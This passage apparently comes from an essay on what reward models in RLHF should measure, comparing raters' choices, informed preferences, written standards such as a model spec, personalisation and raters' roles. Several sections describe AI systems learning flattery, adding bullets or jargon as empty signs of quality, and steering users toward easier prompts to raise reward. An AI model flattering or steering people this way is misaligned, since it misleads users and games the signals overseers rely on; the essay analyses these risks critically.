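Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that an ideal reward model would agree with people on every edited pair, so it would favour a feature about as often as people do. People chose the version with a list about 90% of the time, so on this view a reward model indifferent to lists would be mistaken. The rule stops developers from dismissing other people's tastes as superficial. It can also count against an impressive-looking feature such as jargon, which people usually rejected.

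But people also respond to things that mislead them, such as flattery and a confident tone. Holding other features fixed doesn't solve this problem, because if we edited only the tone of the wrong answer about the two medicines, we might well find that raters do prefer the confident version.

Even a reward model meant to copy people's preferences imposes some standard on them. Suppose raters choose answer A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal, so it predicts 50% for every pair. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses circular preferences to argue that developers should align models with standards chosen in advance, not just with observed preferences, because most people accept certain rules of rational choice. But a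 rule against circular preferences is a very weak standard, and it doesn't determine whether flattery should count.

A better way to handle misled raters is to inform them. Once they know about the dosage error, most would presumably stop choosing the confident answer, and nobody would have to rule that confidence doesn't count. But the target of alignment would then change from what people choose to what they would choose if they knew more.

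### What raters would endorse if they knew more

Philosophers and economists have debated this target for decades. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a desire counts as rational if the person still has it after repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant information.

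Peter Railton refined this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

The refinement matters for rating answers. A pharmacist who already knows how the two medicines interact has no use for either answer, so asking what fully informed people want to read would not help us choose between them. But the pharmacist can easily say which answer a worried layperson should get.

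This rule keeps the preferences for honesty, for length when the extra words are informative, and for bullet points when they make an answer easier to use. The case for keeping flattery is weaker, although some people who know that praise is empty may still want it after a bad day.

Refusals are harder to justify by what a better-informed person would want, because a would-be poisoner who learns more about poisons won't start to prefer a refusal. Harsanyi dealt with such cases by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, and Robert Goodin defended filtering preferences more generally in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). But while we can justify correcting a preference by what the person would want, excluding one requires a moral judgement that the person may reject.

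Critics also doubt that more information always improves a preference. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly imagining other people's digestion might put someone off eating in company, though it isn't irrational to enjoy a shared dinner. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person can't know what it's like to live every possible life. Someone who knows all the alternatives can't also experience the life of an Amish person who doesn't. Defining an ideal rater also risks circularity. If the rater must have good moral judgement, we need to know what that is first. But a rater who only needs facts and logic could still be cruel.

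These objections have less force against a modest version of the rule, which doesn't require raters of AI answers to know every possible life. A developer could have raters choose between answers, give them a pharmacist's list of the errors in the answers, and let them choose again. The second choice is better evidence of what they would endorse, although it depends on which facts the developer chose to supply.

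No such test can deal with preferences that change for reasons other than learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution but note that preferences also change when people take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Suppose someone comes to prefer flattering replies after a year of receiving them. They may already know every relevant fact, so information alone can't settle whether to respect the old preference or the new one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if alignment only means satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that changes what they want.

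### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment. A preference only ranks one option above another, while people usually have reasons for the ranking, such as honesty or helpfulness. They describe people as evaluating the options on several values, weighing those values against each other where they can, and then choosing. A model that learns only the final choice may not extend it to new cases in ways people would endorse. We saw this problem when a rater picked the long answer about the medicines and we couldn't tell why.

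Weighing can also fail when two answers are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better answer, but sometimes it doesn't. A single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is rather than what they would like for themselves. This description fits OpenAI's contractors, who tried to work out what customers had wanted, but not LMArena's voters, who judge replies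 to their own prompts.

Other researchers have taken up the critique. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a deployed model is optimised for preferences at one point in time, while its users keep changing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

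Pattison (2025) gives the most direct defence of preference-based methods in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*. He compares them to non-ideal theory in political philosophy, which tries to reduce injustice step by step without first describing a perfectly just society. Developers who use RLHF similarly collect judgements of better and worse, reduce known harms and revise their models. In a later version of the argument, Pattison responds to critics who find these methods normatively thin. He argues that the lack of fixed principles is a strength when values are complex and people disagree.

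He argues that the available option most like the ideal may not be the best one available. The ideal answer about the medicines might be both confident and correct. But if a model can't be sure of the facts, a hedged answer is better than a confident guess, even though the guess looks more like the ideal. Comparing the available answers with each other, rather than with the ideal, avoids choosing the guess because of that resemblance.

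Pattison's argument is a good reason to use comparisons, and it supports working without a complete theory of quality, but teams still need some standards. A team that trains a model to avoid hate speech, for example, has already decided that hate speech is bad. Comparisons will also mislead training if raters can't tell a confident guess from a correct answer.

### Following a written standard

Developers can also write down what should count, either in a rubric for a single task or in a constitution, a list of principles for judging answers. The best argument for this is that people can read and dispute a written standard.

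OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around a few underlying values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes respecting firm safety boundaries. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

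Under this standard, alignment should keep honesty and refusals of dangerous requests even if raters vote against them. Flattery that wrongly convinces people they were right in a quarrel is hard to reconcile with honesty or human agency.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version with a section on appropriate style, which gave default guidance on formatting and mentioned neat bullet points. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the revision drops most of the style rules. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. For length and bullet points, the written standard is now mostly to follow people's preferences, which a developer still has to learn from data.

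Some principles are easy to apply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives the example of maximising length, which anyone can check by counting characters. Honesty and care take more judgement, and they can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. For example, rejecting praise that is both false and dangerous doesn't show how much honest praise to give someone who has come to depend on it.

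The effect of a written standard also depends on which model applies it. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human preferences and had GPT-4o write a constitution that explained the reversed labels. Following this constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with new reversed labels from 27% to 66%, so a written standard can override a model's usual preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution.

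*Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment* argues that principles fixed in advance are rigid and disconnected from practical effects, and proposes deriving principles from the observed effects of AI systems instead. Developers could answer much of this objection by revising their standards as evidence comes in. The experiments on flattery are a good example of such evidence, though we still need to judge that making people less willing to make amends is bad.

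### Keeping different parts for different users

A single standard may still suit some users badly. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with our aspirations and not our flaws, criticises RLHF for averaging away contested judgements. For instance, a reward model trained on everyone's choices in Community Alignment would favour lists even for the minority of annotators who prefer paragraphs.

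Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, let a user's stated preference count for more or less without retraining the language model. They treat the reward as the sum of a part related to the question and a part related to the preference. If we ignore a discount factor, the score of answer y to question x with stated preference p is

(1 − λ) · log π(y | x) + λ · log π(y | x, p)

Here π is the probability that the language model writes the answer. A λ above 1 gives the preference more weight than the model normally would, and a λ below 1 gives it less.

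In one of their examples, a user wants enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games. Suppose the log probability of an answer that suggests games is −20 without the stated preference and −26 with it. For an answer that suggests studying with friends, the figures are −24 and −25.

| λ | Score for games | Score for studying with friends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −24 |
| 1 | −26 | −25 |
| 2 | −32 | −26 |

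The answer about friends wins whenever λ is above 0.8. However, the question part reflects how the language model answers when nobody states a preference, including any tendency to pad or flatter that it learned in training, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

Personalisation becomes risky when users want things that harm them or other people. A user who dislikes disagreement could get more flattery as λ rises, and one who dislikes refusals could get dangerous instructions. A natural solution is to personalise bullets, length and tone while holding honesty and refusals fixed. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which users direct the model's work within limits set by developers and the company. But the individual user's preferences can't determine what to hold fixed.

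Models could also misread people, since the attempts described earlier to recover individual tastes had little success. Findeis and colleagues suggest personal constitutions, lists of principles inferred from one person's choices. People can read and edit these lists, so they could delete a mistaken principle before it affects many answers.

### Where the rules disagree

| Feature | Prompt-dependent part only | What people respond to | Informed preference | Revised Model Spec | Each user's preference |
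|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | Keep | Depends on the raters | Keep only if we exclude harmful aims | Keep | Often drop |
| Honesty | Mostly lost | Keep where people notice errors | Keep | Keep | Keep for most users |
| Correct grammar | Mostly lost | Keep | Keep | Probably keep, as part of reliable work | Keep unless the user wants otherwise |
| Length | Keep what varies with the task | Keep what people like at equal content | Keep if informative | Mostly left to context | User's choice |
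| Flattery | Keep if its appeal varies with the prompt | Keep where it works | Mostly drop | Drop | Keep for users who want it |
| Bullet points | Keep what varies with the task | Keep | Keep if useful | Mostly left to context | User's choice |

Some of these entries are our inferences, especially for the Model Spec, whose values still need interpretation. But the rules disagree even about minor features. Suppose using a list adds 1.5 to a response's score on the average prompt but only 0.4 in a condolence note, so 60% of raters choose the bulleted note. A reward model that matches raters' choices will favour bullets there. One that keeps only the prompt-dependent part will give bullets 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 and favour paragraphs. Most of us would probably agree with the second model, although only 40% of raters chose paragraphs. If raters imagined receiving the note themselves, they might change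 their minds, and we would then have a reason to favour paragraphs that doesn't depend on what people prefer on other prompts.

### When a fair sign of quality stops working

All these rules become harder to apply once developers optimise for the reward. A feature can be a fair sign of quality in ordinary data but become useless once a model learns to produce it.

Suppose careful writers tend to use bullets, so 80% of bulleted answers about medicines are correct, compared with 60% of the others. A rater who can't check the facts sees one answer of each kind. The chance that only the bulleted answer is correct is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the other is correct is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When exactly one is correct, it is therefore the bulleted one 73% of the time, so choosing that answer is sensible. But if training then adds bullets to every answer without improving the facts, the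 rater can no longer use bullets to judge accuracy.

A true and useful warning is part of what makes an answer good, even if a model adds it only because training rewarded warnings. Bullets, by contrast, were a sign of quality because the careful writers who used them also got their facts right.

Raters can value a feature both for itself and as a sign of something else. Suppose they value bullets at +0.9 when they can't check the facts, but only at +0.3 when they know that both answers are correct. The +0.3 reflects how much easier bullets make the answer to read, and the other +0.6 reflects what they suggest about accuracy. A developer filtering answers that people have already written can reasonably use the full +0.9, but one training a model to write answers should reward only the +0.3, because the model can add bullets without becoming more accurate.

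Jargon may be a real example, since it was slightly more common in winning answers, but people usually disliked it when GPT-4o added it. Expert writers may use more jargon, which would make it a useful sign of expertise until a model uses it everywhere. The preference for lists looks more robust because it held up in the edited pairs.

The informed-preference rule deals with this problem fairly directly, because raters who are told which answers are correct no longer have a reason to use bullets as a clue to correctness. Copying people's choices from ordinary data does much worse. Keeping only the part of a preference that depends on the prompt would remove a bonus for bullets that was the same on every prompt, but not a bonus for jargon that was larger on medical questions.

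Optimisation can also affect the prompts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system optimised for rewards across several contexts has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easier to satisfy. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the flattering one leads to an easy follow-up question, where answers score 3 on average, and the honest one leads to a hard question, where they average 1. If training adds up the scores over the conversation, the flattering reply will average 2 points more than the honest one.

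That gain could come entirely from the term that depends only on the prompt, which preference labels don't determine. This term no longer cancels across a conversation, because one reply can change the next prompt. A system that optimises each reply separately has no incentive to steer the conversation towards prompts where this term is higher.

### Who decides what is spurious?

If a stock opening phrase changes no rater's choice, we can call it spurious without judging quality ourselves, but only in the sense that those choices don't depend on it. This makes raters' choices the target, which is itself a view about what the reward should measure. Flattery can change raters' choices, so we need another standard to call it spurious. That standard can be partial. We can discount flattery without a theory of the perfect answer, as long as we think misleading people is bad.

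The next question is whose standard it should be. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. The developer can overrule them whenever they get it wrong.
- **Evidence.** Raters provide information about something, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. The developer should take it seriously even when it is unwelcome.
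- **Authority.** A representative group has some right to settle how the system behaves, even if there is no correct answer to discover.

Raters' different roles call for different data. Raters in the extension role can be asked which answer best fits company policy, while those in the authority role can be asked whether a system should be able to produce an answer at all. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are identifying facts or applying the developer's policy, but we shouldn't expect it when they represent a divided public. If 65% of a representative sample prefers lists, the other 35% haven't made a mistake, and a developer who wants to describe public taste should keep the percentage, not just the majority preference.

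Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for annotators in each. For the medicines answer, pharmacists could provide evidence about accuracy, a sample of users could show whether bullets help them, and the developer could set the policy on dangerous requests or hand that decision to a representative panel. This split takes account of the earlier finding that crowdworkers miss errors in confident texts, because a vote on the whole answer would not count as evidence about its facts.

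Splitting the judgements gives the developer several scores but no rule for combining them. If pharmacists find a small error in an answer that users find much clearer, someone still has to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Neither group was asked to do that, and the people best placed to do it may be patients who have been told what the error could do to them.
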